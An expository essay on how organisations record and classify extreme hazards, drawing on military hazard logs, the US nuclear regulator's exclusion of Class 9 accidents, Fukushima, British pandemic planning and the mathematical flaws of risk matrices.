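# How risk classification and documentation shape organisational responses to extreme hazards

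## What hazard records are and what they are for

Hazard records are documents in which an organisation lists the ways its technology could hurt people, rates each one, and writes down what it intends to do about it. Nuclear operators, space agencies, aircraft makers, oil companies and armed forces keep them, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to publish their own versions. They go by names such as hazard log, hazard tracking system, risk register and safety case. In these records, a *hazard* is a condition or event that could cause harm, such as a leaking fuel line. *Risk* combines how much harm a hazard could do with how likely that harm is.

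The obvious purpose of a hazard record is to stop people forgetting a danger and to make a named person responsible for dealing with it. A record also serves to reassure outsiders that the organisation has its hazards under control. For ordinary hazards, these two purposes are mostly compatible. It is less clear whether they remain so when a hazard could destroy the organisation or a city, and whether the record then changes anyone's decisions.

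### One valve, from start to finish

Suppose a chemical plant stores a toxic liquid in a tank whose fill valve can stick open. The steps in this example come from two military texts that describe the procedure in detail, the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) and the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard known as MIL-STD-882E.

To identify hazards, engineers and operators first work through a checklist and ask what could go wrong, including what happens if the valve doesn't close. In a companion procedure, the UK Ministry of Defence gives two reasons for structuring this brainstorm. It lowers the chance of missing an important hazard, and it lets the team demonstrate that it has been thorough, so the process is meant partly to reassure from the first meeting.

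The valve then gets an entry in the *hazard log*, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as a constantly updated record of a system's hazards, the accidents they could cause and the steps that lead from hazard to accident. The entry has a reference number, a short description, the status "open" and the chain of events that leads to harm: the valve sticks, the tank overfills, liquid runs out, vapour reaches a worker. The log should cover conceivable accidents as well as those that have already happened.

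Next comes the rating. The US Department of Defense uses four severity categories, from Negligible to Catastrophic, and six levels of likelihood. Vapour could kill someone, so the team writes "Catastrophic". Valves of this type do stick now and then, so it writes "Occasional", which means that the accident is likely to occur sometime in the life of the tank. A *risk matrix*, a table that turns the two labels into a priority level, gives "High" for that pair. (Matrices of this kind can rank risks in the wrong order, but the procedure leans on them all the same.)

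The team now looks for a control, using the American standard's order of preference. The first choice is a design that removes the hazard. The next is a design change that makes the accident less likely or less severe, followed by engineered safety devices, then alarms, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective clothing. Teams should avoid relying on that last group alone for a hazard that could kill. At the plant, the best control would be a tank with more free space than any delivery could fill. The manager decides that this costs too much and buys a second valve that shuts automatically when the level gets too high. One person is responsible for fitting the valve, and somebody tests it and records the result.

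When the engineers rate the hazard again, its severity is unchanged because the vapour could still kill, and only the likelihood has changed. The priority falls to Serious if they now call the accident "Remote", or to Medium if they call it "Improbable". The rating also determines who can accept the risk. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules in 2013, a program manager could accept a Medium risk alone, while a Serious one went to a program executive officer and a High one to the acquisition chief of the service or agency.

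Some risk remains because both valves could fail on the same day, and a manager has to accept that risk before anyone works near the tank. The American standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is "willing to accept without additional mitigation". The definition includes no number, so a risk becomes acceptable when a person of the right rank accepts it. Somebody has to decide, and the rule at least attaches a name to the decision, but the signature is then evidence of how much risk the signer was willing to accept as well as of how safe the tank is.

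British projects apply a different test, which is whether risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Roughly, this means that reducing them further would cost far more than it was worth. Equipment should not enter service until someone has formally declared its risks ALARP. The UK Ministry of Defence lets a project make this declaration while some safety measures are still outstanding, but only in exceptional military circumstances and under strict guidelines.

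After sign-off, the administrator closes the entry but keeps it in the log, and returns to it if the design changes or a valve sticks during a test. The administrator can also close an entry because the team has marked it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", with a written justification. The second label deserves particular attention with extreme hazards, because it is easy to judge a catastrophe not credible when nobody has ever seen one.

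### Who writes the records, and who reads them

Engineers supply most of the log's content, but on a British defence project only its administrator can edit it, and everyone else has read-only access. The main contractor often runs the log while the system is in development and hands it to the ministry's own team once the system is in service. Managers and safety committees tend to work from a hazard log report, a snapshot of the log on a given date. Auditors and regulators may inspect the log itself. The log is also the main source for the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The public sees much less, usually a document written for publication, such as an emergency plan or, in AI, a *system card*, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

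The UK Ministry of Defence warns its projects that a hazard log could come up in legal proceedings, and asks them to keep it accurate and complete for that reason. But the warning could make the log less accurate. An engineer who wants money for a second valve has reason to describe the first one as alarmingly as the facts allow. A company lawyer may read that description as proof that the company knew of the danger. To avoid this, people may choose milder wording that understates the hazard, even if nobody lies.

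In his briefing *The Risk Management of Everything*, the accounting scholar Michael Power separates primary risks from secondary ones. For the plant, the primary risk is the vapour and the secondary risk is blame. Power argues that professions, insurers and governments, whose job was to handle risks for others, increasingly attend to risks to themselves. A well-kept log entry can reduce the plant's risk of being blamed without reducing the risk from the vapour.

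### From missile silos to boardrooms

Formal hazard records grew out of military engineering. Before the 1940s, designers dealt with the obvious dangers first and corrected the rest as they turned up, a method known in aviation as fly-fix-fly. The textbook chapter *The History of System Safety* notes that this worked best with low, slow aircraft. It was no use for nuclear weapons or space travel, which had to be safe the first time.

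According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), nobody on the American Atlas and Titan missile programmes of the 1950s was responsible for the safety of the whole system. Each engineer answered for the reliability of one component, and problems where components connected went unnoticed. Within eighteen months of the 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos during testing. The discipline of *system safety* developed in response, and it analyses the whole machine and its operators together. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) distinguishes it from reliability engineering. A stuck valve illustrates the difference, because it can make a tank overfill even though the tank's walls, pipes and gauges all work as specified.

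The Air Force issued a system safety specification for ballistic missiles in 1962, and the first MIL-STD-882, for all the services, followed in July 1969. Early versions sorted hazards by how bad the accident would be. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) added categories for how likely it was and made formal acceptance of the remaining risk a central part of the process. The US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a lightly amended version of the 2012 text, has since replaced the 1977 revision. According to 2024 slides by DeLuca, a working group was to recommend whether to revise the standard or adopt a non-government one. Civilian users included NASA from the 1960s, the Department of Energy from the 1970s and the process industries by the 1990s.

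The *risk register*, the version that most companies and ministries now keep, also has origins in accounting. It lists financial and legal risks alongside physical ones. In Britain the push came partly from the Turnbull report of 1999, on internal control in companies, and *Business Risk Management in Government* cites evidence that the report also influenced the public sector. A review of Power's later book *Organized Uncertainty* describes how internal control, originally an accountant's idea, gradually turned into risk management, and how the internal auditor became a risk manager.

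### Why extreme hazards strain the procedure

The valve was an easy case. Valves stick often enough for someone to count the failures. Engineers can open and shut the new valve a thousand times before the plant relies on it. If they still misjudge it, the company cannot bring back a dead worker, but it can pay for the damage and correct the log.

There is usually very little failure data for an extreme hazard. The US Department of Defense prefers numerical data where a project has them, and treats "Improbable" as generally meaning less than one in a million. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if a system completes *n* trials without a failure, one can be about 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Supporting a rate of one in a million from experience alone therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If all 71 Atlas F missiles had each passed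 a single test, the fleet's record would only have ruled out failure rates above roughly 4 percent. Engineers can do better by testing parts separately and multiplying their failure rates together. This works if the parts fail independently, which is a risky assumption given what happened at the joints between components in the missile programmes. Where there are no data, the team is instructed to use the standard's verbal descriptions, so an "Improbable" rating for an extreme hazard is usually somebody's judgement.

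Organisations also cannot rely on trial and error for extreme hazards. A hazard log improves when something goes wrong and the administrator updates the entry. If the first event is the catastrophe, the update comes too late to help.

In the American standard, the Catastrophic category begins at one death or $10 million of damage and has no upper limit, so a leak that kills one worker and a release that kills a town get the same label. Accepting a risk also means something different when the possible loss is that large. A manager who accepts the risk of a ruined tank accepts damage that the company can pay for. Nobody can compensate for the loss of a town, and most of the people who would bear it have never heard of the form used to accept the risk.

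### Three things the records might do

The most hopeful possibility is that hazard records improve control. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* argues that engineers usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, but that a thorough analysis of its hazards can still prevent whole classes of them. The oversized tank, for example, protects the worker whatever makes the valve stick. In a real case, a safety engineer on the US Air Force's PAVE LOW helicopter found that a loss of voltage in one radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. He checked two other aircraft types that used the same system, and the Air Force quickly barred all of them from certain low-level missions until it had a fix. One might object that the engineer's alertness, rather than the paperwork, produced this result.

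Comparisons between whole programmes don't settle whether formal system safety work reduces accidents either. The US Navy's F-4 fighter had no formal system safety programme, while the F-14 airframe did. Up to 1981, material failures caused 9.52 accidents per 100,000 flight hours on the F-4 and 5.77 on the F-14. But the F-14 was also a newer design from a different contractor, and either fact could explain the gap.

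A second possibility is that the records barely change daily work. Sociologists call this *decoupling*, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal procedures and its daily work. The idea comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argue that organisations adopt the departments, professions and procedures that society expects of a properly run organisation. Doing so brings them legitimacy and money and protects them against claims of negligence, whether or not the procedures help with the work. But the procedures are too general to fit every case, so following them to the letter often gets in the way. Close inspection would only put the mismatch on record, so managers inspect lightly, leave the details to professionals, and count activities instead of results (in one of the paper's examples, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them). Everyone assumes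 that everyone else is acting in good faith, and the gap persists.

Meyer and Rowan expect less of this where customers can easily judge the product, and more in places like schools, where they can't. Their paper is theoretical, and its examples don't include hazard logs. But protection from rare catastrophes seems similarly hard to judge, because a year without a disaster looks the same whether the log was excellent or empty. In 1946 the engineer William Stieglitz made a similar complaint about aircraft, that when no accident happens, nobody can prove that a particular design feature prevented it.

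Work that is decoupled from its records can still be safe. In Meyer and Rowan's account, people commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. The plant's operators may keep the tank safe through habits that never appear in the log, in which case the log contributes little to that safety.

A third, worse possibility is that records lower vigilance. Suppose the operators used to watch the level gauge during every delivery, but stopped once the entry for the valve was closed. If the second valve then fails, the plant is less safe than it was before the hazard was recorded. Sociologists have described larger versions of this. Lee Clarke's *fantasy documents* are plans that cannot work as written but assure their readers that a disaster can be controlled. Diane Vaughan's *normalization of deviance* is the gradual redefinition of a warning sign as acceptable because nothing has yet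 gone wrong. The volume of records can also contribute, and the UK Ministry of Defence cautions that adding too much to a badly structured log may overload it and obscure the hazards it is meant to track.

One organisation can show all three effects, on different hazards or in different years, and they are hard to tell apart afterwards. If the tank overflows, investigators will find the same complete, signed entry whether the operators ignored the log or trusted it too much. To tell which happened, they need evidence of whether anyone watched the gauge before the entry was closed and whether anyone kept watching it afterwards.

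## Accident categories that leave out the worst case

Nuclear regulators have treated a whole category of accidents as not credible for almost every plant they licensed, much as a project team marks a single hazard "not considered credible". In the United States, that category contained the accidents that could do the most harm, and the written justification was one paragraph long.

### What a plant has to withstand

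A *design-basis accident* is an accident that a nuclear plant must be able to withstand, and anything worse is "beyond design basis". For a water-cooled reactor, for example, the regulator asks the designer to suppose that the largest cooling-water pipe breaks. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the designer has to show that emergency pumps would refill the reactor in time. The designer also has to show that the containment, the thick concrete and steel structure around the reactor, would hold in nearly all the radioactive material that escaped from the fuel. If the calculations don't show this, the plant needs bigger pumps or a stronger containment.

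Engineers do not have to design equipment, such as pumps, to handle an accident beyond the design basis. That may be reasonable, since every design needs a limit. But people can easily come to treat the design basis, which is a decision about what to build for, as a finding about what can happen. Roughly this happened in American reactor licensing in the 1970s.

### Nine classes, eight of them discussed

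The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. For a reactor, those effects include the effects of accidents. In December 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, proposed an annex to its licensing rules that set out which accidents a utility had to discuss. *Accident Considerations Under NEPA*, a later staff paper by Denton, reproduces the annex in full.

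The Commission sorted accidents into nine classes. Class 1 covered trivial incidents, which utilities could ignore because they did no harm. Classes 2 to 7 covered small releases, leaking waste tanks, defective fuel and fuel-handling accidents, such as a dropped cask. Class 8 contained the design-basis accidents, including large pipe breaks and broken steam lines. Class 9 was for "successive failures more severe than those postulated for the design basis". The best-known example is a core melt, in which the fuel melts and may break through the structures meant to contain it.

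The Commission conceded that Class 9 accidents could have severe consequences. But it held that their probability was "so small that their environmental risk is extremely low", and told applicants that they need not discuss them. It based this judgement on the plants' several physical barriers, quality assurance, regular testing and conservative designs. These are sensible ways to try to prevent accidents, but the Commission gave no estimate of how often they would fail.

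Classes 1 to 8 each covered particular events, and Class 9 covered all remaining accidents. The Commission was therefore claiming a very low probability for a collection of accidents that it had not listed and that had nothing in common except that the plant was not designed for them.

Two smaller provisions also made the accident sections more reassuring. The environmental reports did not use the pessimistic assumptions from engineers' safety reviews, because the Commission thought they would greatly exaggerate the risk. For most accidents, applicants had to assume weather that would leave only a tenth as much radioactive material in the air at a given spot as the weather assumed in the safety guides. An applicant could leave out a Class 8 accident as well by showing that its risk was as low as the risk supposed for Class 9, even though nobody had calculated the Class 9 risk.

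The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item A-33*, a later summary of the issue, describes the typical accident section as a two-page narrative explaining why the risks were low and a one-page table of consequences that excluded Class 9. Denton estimated that the work took about one working day per plant. The reviews all concluded that the risks were very low, as would be expected when the table left out the largest accidents.

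Safety engineers had their own, much longer reviews, but these were built around the same Class 8 accidents, and the staff did not plan to extend them to core melts until after 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged that the environmental statement was typically the only licensing document that the public and other agencies paid much attention to. People living near a proposed reactor could not learn from it what the worst accident would do.

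### How an unsupported claim became settled law

Members of the public objected as soon as the annex came out. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1980), a memorandum that records the decision to withdraw the annex, lists the main criticisms. The most damaging was that the Commission had supplied no analysis to show that Class 9 accidents were improbable enough to ignore. Critics also complained that the annex discussed probability only in very general terms, that prescribing assumptions in advance would not lead to objective analysis, and that the classes didn't fit reactors cooled by gas or liquid metal.

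The Commission did not answer them, and it never turned the annex into a final rule, so a proposal that was formally "under consideration" governed environmental statements for more than eight years. During this time, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of the Interior pressed for numerical estimates of Class 9 accidents. From 1973, the staff replied by describing a large study of reactor risk then in progress, and the Environmental Protection Agency agreed that the standard text could wait for its results.

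Opponents of nuclear plants went to court instead. In the leading case, *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. U.S.* (1975), a local group challenged two reactors that Duke Power wanted to build about 17 miles from Charlotte, North Carolina. The group argued that the environmental statement had not properly considered an accident that breached the containment. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the licence. The judges reasoned that predictions about the environment are never certain, so an agency has to weigh how probable an event is as well as how bad it would be. At some point, they said, the probability may be so low that the event is "almost totally unworthy of consideration".

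This seems right as a general principle, but the court's grounds for deciding that Class 9 accidents had reached that point are questionable. It quoted an earlier Atomic Energy Commission report in which some experts had declined to give numbers because they thought numbers would be meaningless. Others had put the chance of a major accident between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, a range that spans a factor of 10,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors running for 40 years, the lower figure would mean about four chances in a million of a major accident, and the higher one about 4 percent, which seems too large a chance of catastrophe to leave out of consideration.

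The judges didn't have to resolve this because, as they noted, the group had not disputed the finding of low probability or the method behind it. In later cases, however, the court treated the matter as closed. In *Hodder v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), which concerned a reactor in Florida, the D.C. Circuit called it "well settled" that regulators could leave out Class 9 accidents because they were so improbable. The judges acknowledged that a newer government study had found a significantly higher probability than the old report, but they followed their own precedent, adding that it agreed with the regulator's consistent view.

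The regulator relied on the annex in its environmental statements. The court relied on the regulator and on its own earlier ruling, in which nobody had contested the number. Each step was defensible on its own terms. The Florida decision came out on 26 December 1978, three months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

### The exceptions

By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the old agency's regulatory work in 1975, had departed from the rule in a few cases. One was the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, a planned plant in Tennessee that would have been cooled by liquid metal. The staff had much less experience with such reactors and included a discussion of Class 9 accidents in the environmental statement. For Perryman, a proposed site in a densely populated area, the staff informally compared the harm a Class 9 accident would do there with the harm it would do at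 the alternative sites.

The most revealing exception was Offshore Power Systems' proposal to build nuclear plants on barges. If the core of a floating plant melted through the bottom, it would fall into the water, and radioactive material could spread in ways it could not on land, so the staff analysed the accident. Chilk's memorandum makes clear that they expected different consequences at sea but did not think a core melt was any more likely there.

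This is hard to reconcile with the annex. If a core melt was too improbable to discuss on land, and equally improbable at sea, it should have been too improbable to discuss at sea too. By making the exception, the staff conceded that severe consequences could make an unlikely accident worth examining. The Commission later said that these cases had reminded it that risk depends on both probability and consequences.

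The analysis also seems to have affected the design. In a 1981 letter about the floating plants, Mark, who chaired the Commission's committee of outside safety advisers, mentioned the installation of a "core ladle". This is a bed of heat-resistant material under the reactor, meant to delay molten fuel on its way into the water. A review that stopped at Class 8 would not have led to such a device.

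The exceptions had costs. The Clinch River and floating-plant projects both suffered substantial delays, apparently because the applicants had not realised that the standard guidance covered only a limited range of designs and sites. An applicant had some reason to prefer a predictable rule, even a poorly supported one. And looking at a worst case once did not guarantee that anyone would act on it. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Offshore Power Systems* (1982), the Commission let a licence for eight floating plants take effect without reviewing it first. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky objected that their containments were about six times less able to withstand a hydrogen fire than those of ordinary large plants of the same reactor type. The time to demand a stronger one, he argued, was before the manufacturer had built anything, because afterwards it would be "well nigh impossible".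 (As he expected, the company never built the plants.)

### Withdrawal after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling and part of its core melted. Under the 1971 scheme this was a Class 9 accident, although the containment held and very little radiation escaped. The court in the Charlotte case had described Class 9 as the simultaneous failure of all safety systems, with the core exposed to the open air. Class 9 covered both kinds of accident, so it wasn't much use for describing either.

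Denton, who directed the Commission's office for reactor regulation, set out four options. The Commission could change nothing, which would save staff time but invite more criticism. It could enlarge Class 8 to include accidents like Three Mile Island and keep a smaller Class 9 that nobody had to discuss. This would preserve what he called "a semblance of continuity", but the staff could not say where the new boundary should go. The Commission could write one general statement on accident risks for all plants, which would take a few years. Or it could drop the classes and have the staff assess severe accidents at each plant. Denton recommended this last option. The drawbacks he listed included the extra work and the possibility that people would question the validity of past decisions.

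The commissioners adopted his recommendation in May 1980 by three votes to two (formally two to one, since two of them were absent). They gave four reasons for withdrawing the annex:

- It ruled out discussion of the very accidents that, according to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, dominated the risk.
- The definition of Class 9 was too imprecise to use in policy or as a basis for decisions.
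- Prescribing the assumptions in advance did not help anyone to consider accidents objectively.
- The annex gave too little weight to the detailed measures for preventing and limiting accidents that each plant's safety review examined.

The second and third reasons had been available from the start, and the third repeated one of the original criticisms almost word for word. From then on, environmental statements would have to discuss core melts at the particular site and give roughly equal attention to the probability and consequences of a release.

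The Commission then added two sentences that undercut the new policy. The first said it expected the revised reviews to lead to "similar conclusions" about the environmental risks of accidents. The second said the change should not be read as a lack of confidence in any statement already issued, or as grounds for reopening an old case without special circumstances. Gilinsky and a fellow commissioner, Peter Bradford, dissented from both, calling them "absolutely inconsistent with an even-handed reappraisal" of a position that had been wrong.

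The White House's Council on Environmental Quality sided with them. In an August 1980 letter, filed with Chilk's memorandum, its chairman, Gus Speth, argued that the majority had prejudged reviews that nobody had yet carried out. Knowing the results in advance, he wrote, would take "powers of prediction that the Commission simply does not possess". The Council also worried about timing. Some 95 American reactors had permission to start construction, and about ten were less than a tenth finished. Those designs could still be changed cheaply in response to a new analysis, but only if the Commission did it soon, so the Council's lawyers wanted supplementary statements right away instead of at the operating-licence stage.

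A majority of commissioners may have had honest technical grounds for expecting similar conclusions, since Three Mile Island had released little radiation. But they also had a strong practical motive, because different conclusions would open every licence that rested on the old analyses to challenge, a worry Denton had put on his list. The papers don't show how much each consideration mattered.

The new policy changed the paperwork for later plants. In July 1981, for example, Tedesco asked the Tennessee Valley Authority to analyse severe accidents at its planned Hartsville reactors (*Class 9 Accident Analyses in the Hartsville 1*, 1981). The subject line still used the old "Class 9" label, which the Commission had abolished a year earlier. Plants with finished statements were treated differently. The statement for Diablo Canyon, on the Californian coast, dated from 1973 and had a 1976 supplement,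 but neither discussed a core melt in any detail. Oil exploration had meanwhile revealed an earthquake fault within three miles of the site. Local groups argued that this was the kind of special circumstance that called for a new analysis.

The challengers lost in the D.C. Circuit. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1984), the majority accepted the Commission's view that severe accidents were still highly improbable, and held that the Commission had adopted the new policy voluntarily and could limit it to future plants. The judges considered separately whether an earthquake could cause an accident and whether one could coincide with an unrelated accident. They reasoned that an earthquake should not cause an accident, because the utility had strengthened the plant to survive the largest earthquake that the regulators thought the region could produce. They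 considered an unrelated earthquake and accident at the same moment an extraordinary coincidence.

The Commission used similar reasoning to leave earthquakes out of the plant's emergency planning. It added that if an earthquake wrecked both the plant and its surroundings, an emergency response would be of marginal benefit because of the damage outside. That may be true, but it left the plan least developed for the situation in which people would have been worst off. The argument also depended on the regulators having correctly estimated the largest earthquake.

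### Fukushima

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, a natural event exceeded the plant's design basis and disabled most of its safety systems together. Japan had two relevant boundaries, one for electricity and one for water.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most of the pumps that remove this heat need power. In 1990, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission issued guidance that required plants to cope with a short loss of all alternating current. The commission explained in its commentary on the guidance that designers need not consider a long loss, because workers could be expected to repair the power lines or the emergency generators. This reasoning assumes that the grid and the generators fail separately and that workers can reach them afterwards.

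The utility, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), originally designed the plant for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, based on a wave that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. Its engineers raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. The main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and some 50 minutes later a tsunami of about 14 or 15 metres flooded the site and disabled almost all of the emergency generators. Operators took batteries out of cars to power their instruments. Restoring outside power to the first of the damaged units took more than a week, and by then three cores had melted.

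In 2002 a government earthquake panel concluded that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres into Fukushima Daiichi, close to the height of the tsunami that struck the plant in 2011. Senior managers asked a committee of civil engineers to study the method but did not order protective works, and the tsunami height used in the plant's design stayed the same. TEPCO reported the estimate to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

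How damning this is depends on how good the estimate looked at the time. The engineers had assumed that an earthquake like the one that struck further north in 1896 could happen off Fukushima, and experts disagreed about whether that was realistic. Japanese courts later acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence, partly because the judges did not find the forecast reliable enough. The investigation commission appointed by Japan's parliament was much harsher, concluding in its 2012 report that the accident's direct causes had all been foreseeable.

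Even without being certain of the estimate, TEPCO could have taken smaller measures than building an enormous sea wall, such as putting watertight doors on the generator rooms or keeping batteries and mobile generators on higher ground. But it had little reason to spend money on even these cheap precautions, because under the power guidance a long blackout didn't need to be considered.

### Britain prepares for influenza

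Pandemic planners, like reactor engineers, have to decide how bad an event to prepare for. The British government used a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which is meant to be a severe but plausible version of each risk. Officials left out more extreme versions that they thought too improbable to justify the expense.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), examined the scenarios in the 2019 national risk assessment. In the influenza pandemic scenario, half the population would fall ill and about 820,000 people would die. For an "emerging infectious disease", the category that covered new coronaviruses, the worst case was about 200 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, well below the influenza figure but roughly a thousand times the worst case for its own category.

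The planners had therefore imagined a catastrophe larger than the one that came, but had classified it under a different disease. They based their idea of a new infection on SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that often killed but that health services had contained by isolating patients. That idea did not include a new virus that spread as easily as influenza.

The label mattered because each category came with its own response. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick, obtaining a vaccine and coping with large numbers of deaths. Plans for emerging diseases included isolation and contact tracing, but only for small numbers of patients. Neither set of plans covered slowing a disease that was already widespread. The inquiry found that the government virtually abandoned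 the 2011 strategy as soon as it faced the pandemic.

The exercises followed the same division. A large exercise called Cygnus simulated a severe influenza pandemic in October 2016, and its organisers concluded that the country could not cope with the extreme demands. A smaller exercise, Alice, had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, that February. Its participants discussed quarantine, protective equipment and contact tracing, but neither exercise tested a national lockdown or mass testing.

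The inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range for each kind of risk. Officials had already moved partly in that direction in the 2023 public risk register, which replaced the separate influenza scenario with a respiratory pandemic of unspecified cause and up to 840,000 deaths. In its reply to the inquiry in January 2025, the government promised a full-scale national pandemic exercise, which it held that autumn. The broader label should make it less likely that the next virus fits neither of two plans, but the register still has one headline scenario for a pandemic, and a virus could differ from it in other ways.

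### Are such boundaries justified?

Organisations have good reasons to draw these lines. No design can withstand every imaginable event, and money spent protecting a reactor from a direct hit by a large meteorite would be better spent on inspecting welds. A definite list of accidents also gives designers specific cases to calculate and regulators specific cases to check. Protection against the accidents on the list often helps with worse ones. The containment at Three Mile Island held through a partial core melt, although the Commission had treated core melts as outside the design basis.

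We also can't use these histories to estimate how often such exclusions fail. They are well known because something went wrong, and an exclusion that holds up for fifty years doesn't lead to a public inquiry.

But limited resources justify excluding an event only if somebody has good reason to think it improbable, and all three boundaries were weak on this point. The Atomic Energy Commission offered no analysis. TEPCO had a disputed calculation suggesting the opposite, and kept the old figure while others studied the calculation. The British planners had already judged that a virus could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but they had no good reason to think that only influenza could do it.

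The argument also supports much less than the Atomic Energy Commission took from it. It can justify not building protection against an accident, because building is expensive, but it can't justify failing to describe the accident, which costs little. The Commission spent a working day per plant on accident sections, and could have spent many times that for far less than the cost of changing a reactor. When its successor examined a possible core melt at the barge-mounted plants, it required a modest addition to the design, not protection against every conceivable accident. Car-sized batteries on a hill above Fukushima would have been a similar precaution, but a utility is unlikely to think of it when its guidance is that a long blackout need not be considered.

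## Scoring severity and probability

Once a hazard is on the list, some organisations rate its severity and likelihood in words and others in numbers. Both methods work best for hazards that do limited harm and happen fairly often, and worst for accidents that are very bad and very unlikely.

### The American military matrix

Under the US Department of Defense standard from the valve example, an accident is Negligible if it costs less than $100,000 and nobody misses a day's work. It is Marginal if somebody misses a day or the damage reaches $100,000. It is Critical if it causes one permanent partial disability, puts three people in hospital or does $1 million of damage, and Catastrophic if it kills one person or does $10 million of damage. Each money threshold is ten times the one before, and there is none above $10 million.

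The standard combines these categories with the likelihood levels like this:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth likelihood level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. A team can't use training, warnings or protective clothing, however good, to justify this level.

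Each likelihood level has one definition for a single item and another for a whole fleet, and the two can give very different impressions. "Remote" means that an accident is unlikely but possible during a single item's life, while for a fleet it means that the accident "can reasonably be expected to occur". If each aircraft of a certain type has a one in 2,000 chance of a fatal fault over its life, a fleet of 1,000 has about a 40 percent chance of at least one.

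Catastrophic has no upper limit, so the matrix is least informative about the worst hazards. Improbable has no lower limit either. Two hazards might each have a probability just under one in a million, but one would kill a technician and the other a million people. The expected loss is about a millionth of a death for the first and about one death for the second, yet both are Medium. A fault that keeps breaking cheap parts without hurting anyone is also Medium, because it is Frequent and Negligible. A program manager who sorted the log by priority would find all three together.

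Oil companies' risk matrices can also put losses of very different sizes in the same category. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the trade magazine JPT of a paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, describes a matrix whose top category starts at a loss of $20 million. BP lost roughly $50 billion from the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, about 2,500 times that threshold, and this loss would fall in the same category as one of $20 million.

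Extra categories would help. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* requires each axis to span the full range of possible outcomes, and the American standard lets a programme use its own categories with formal approval. A team could add a category for accidents that kill more than 1,000 people, but it will only do so if somebody already believes that such an accident could happen. The new top category would be open-ended too.

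### Rankings that come out backwards

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this lumping together of very different risks "range compression". It is one of several mathematical faults he found, along with poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than one in ten. Two hazards in the same box are tied, and two in different boxes may still be impossible to order because each box covers a wide range of risks and the ranges overlap.

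The most surprising fault is that a matrix can give the smaller risk the higher rating. Cox showed this with the simplest possible matrix, which has two categories on each axis. Frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything from 0.5 upwards counts as high. A hazard that is high on both axes gets a "high" rating, one that is low on both gets "low", and one that is high on a single axis gets "medium". The true size of the risk is frequency times severity. Now suppose that the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones, so that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. Some examples:

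| Frequency | Severity | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.090 |

The pattern holds for every point on the line. If the frequency is *f*, the risk is *f* × (0.75 − *f*), which is largest when *f* is 0.375 and falls on either side. The "low" hazards, with *f* between 0.25 and 0.5, all have risks above 0.125, while the "medium" hazards, with *f* outside that range, all have risks of 0.125 or less. Cox calls matrices used on hazards like these "worse than useless" because a manager who always dealt with a medium hazard before a low one would choose wrongly every time, whereas one who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

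The result depends heavily on how the hazards are distributed. If they are scattered evenly over the square, the average medium risk is three times the average low one, and the matrix does a reasonable job. But Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, think that real hazards often lie along a downward-sloping line instead, because organisations have already worked hard to make their most serious hazards rare.

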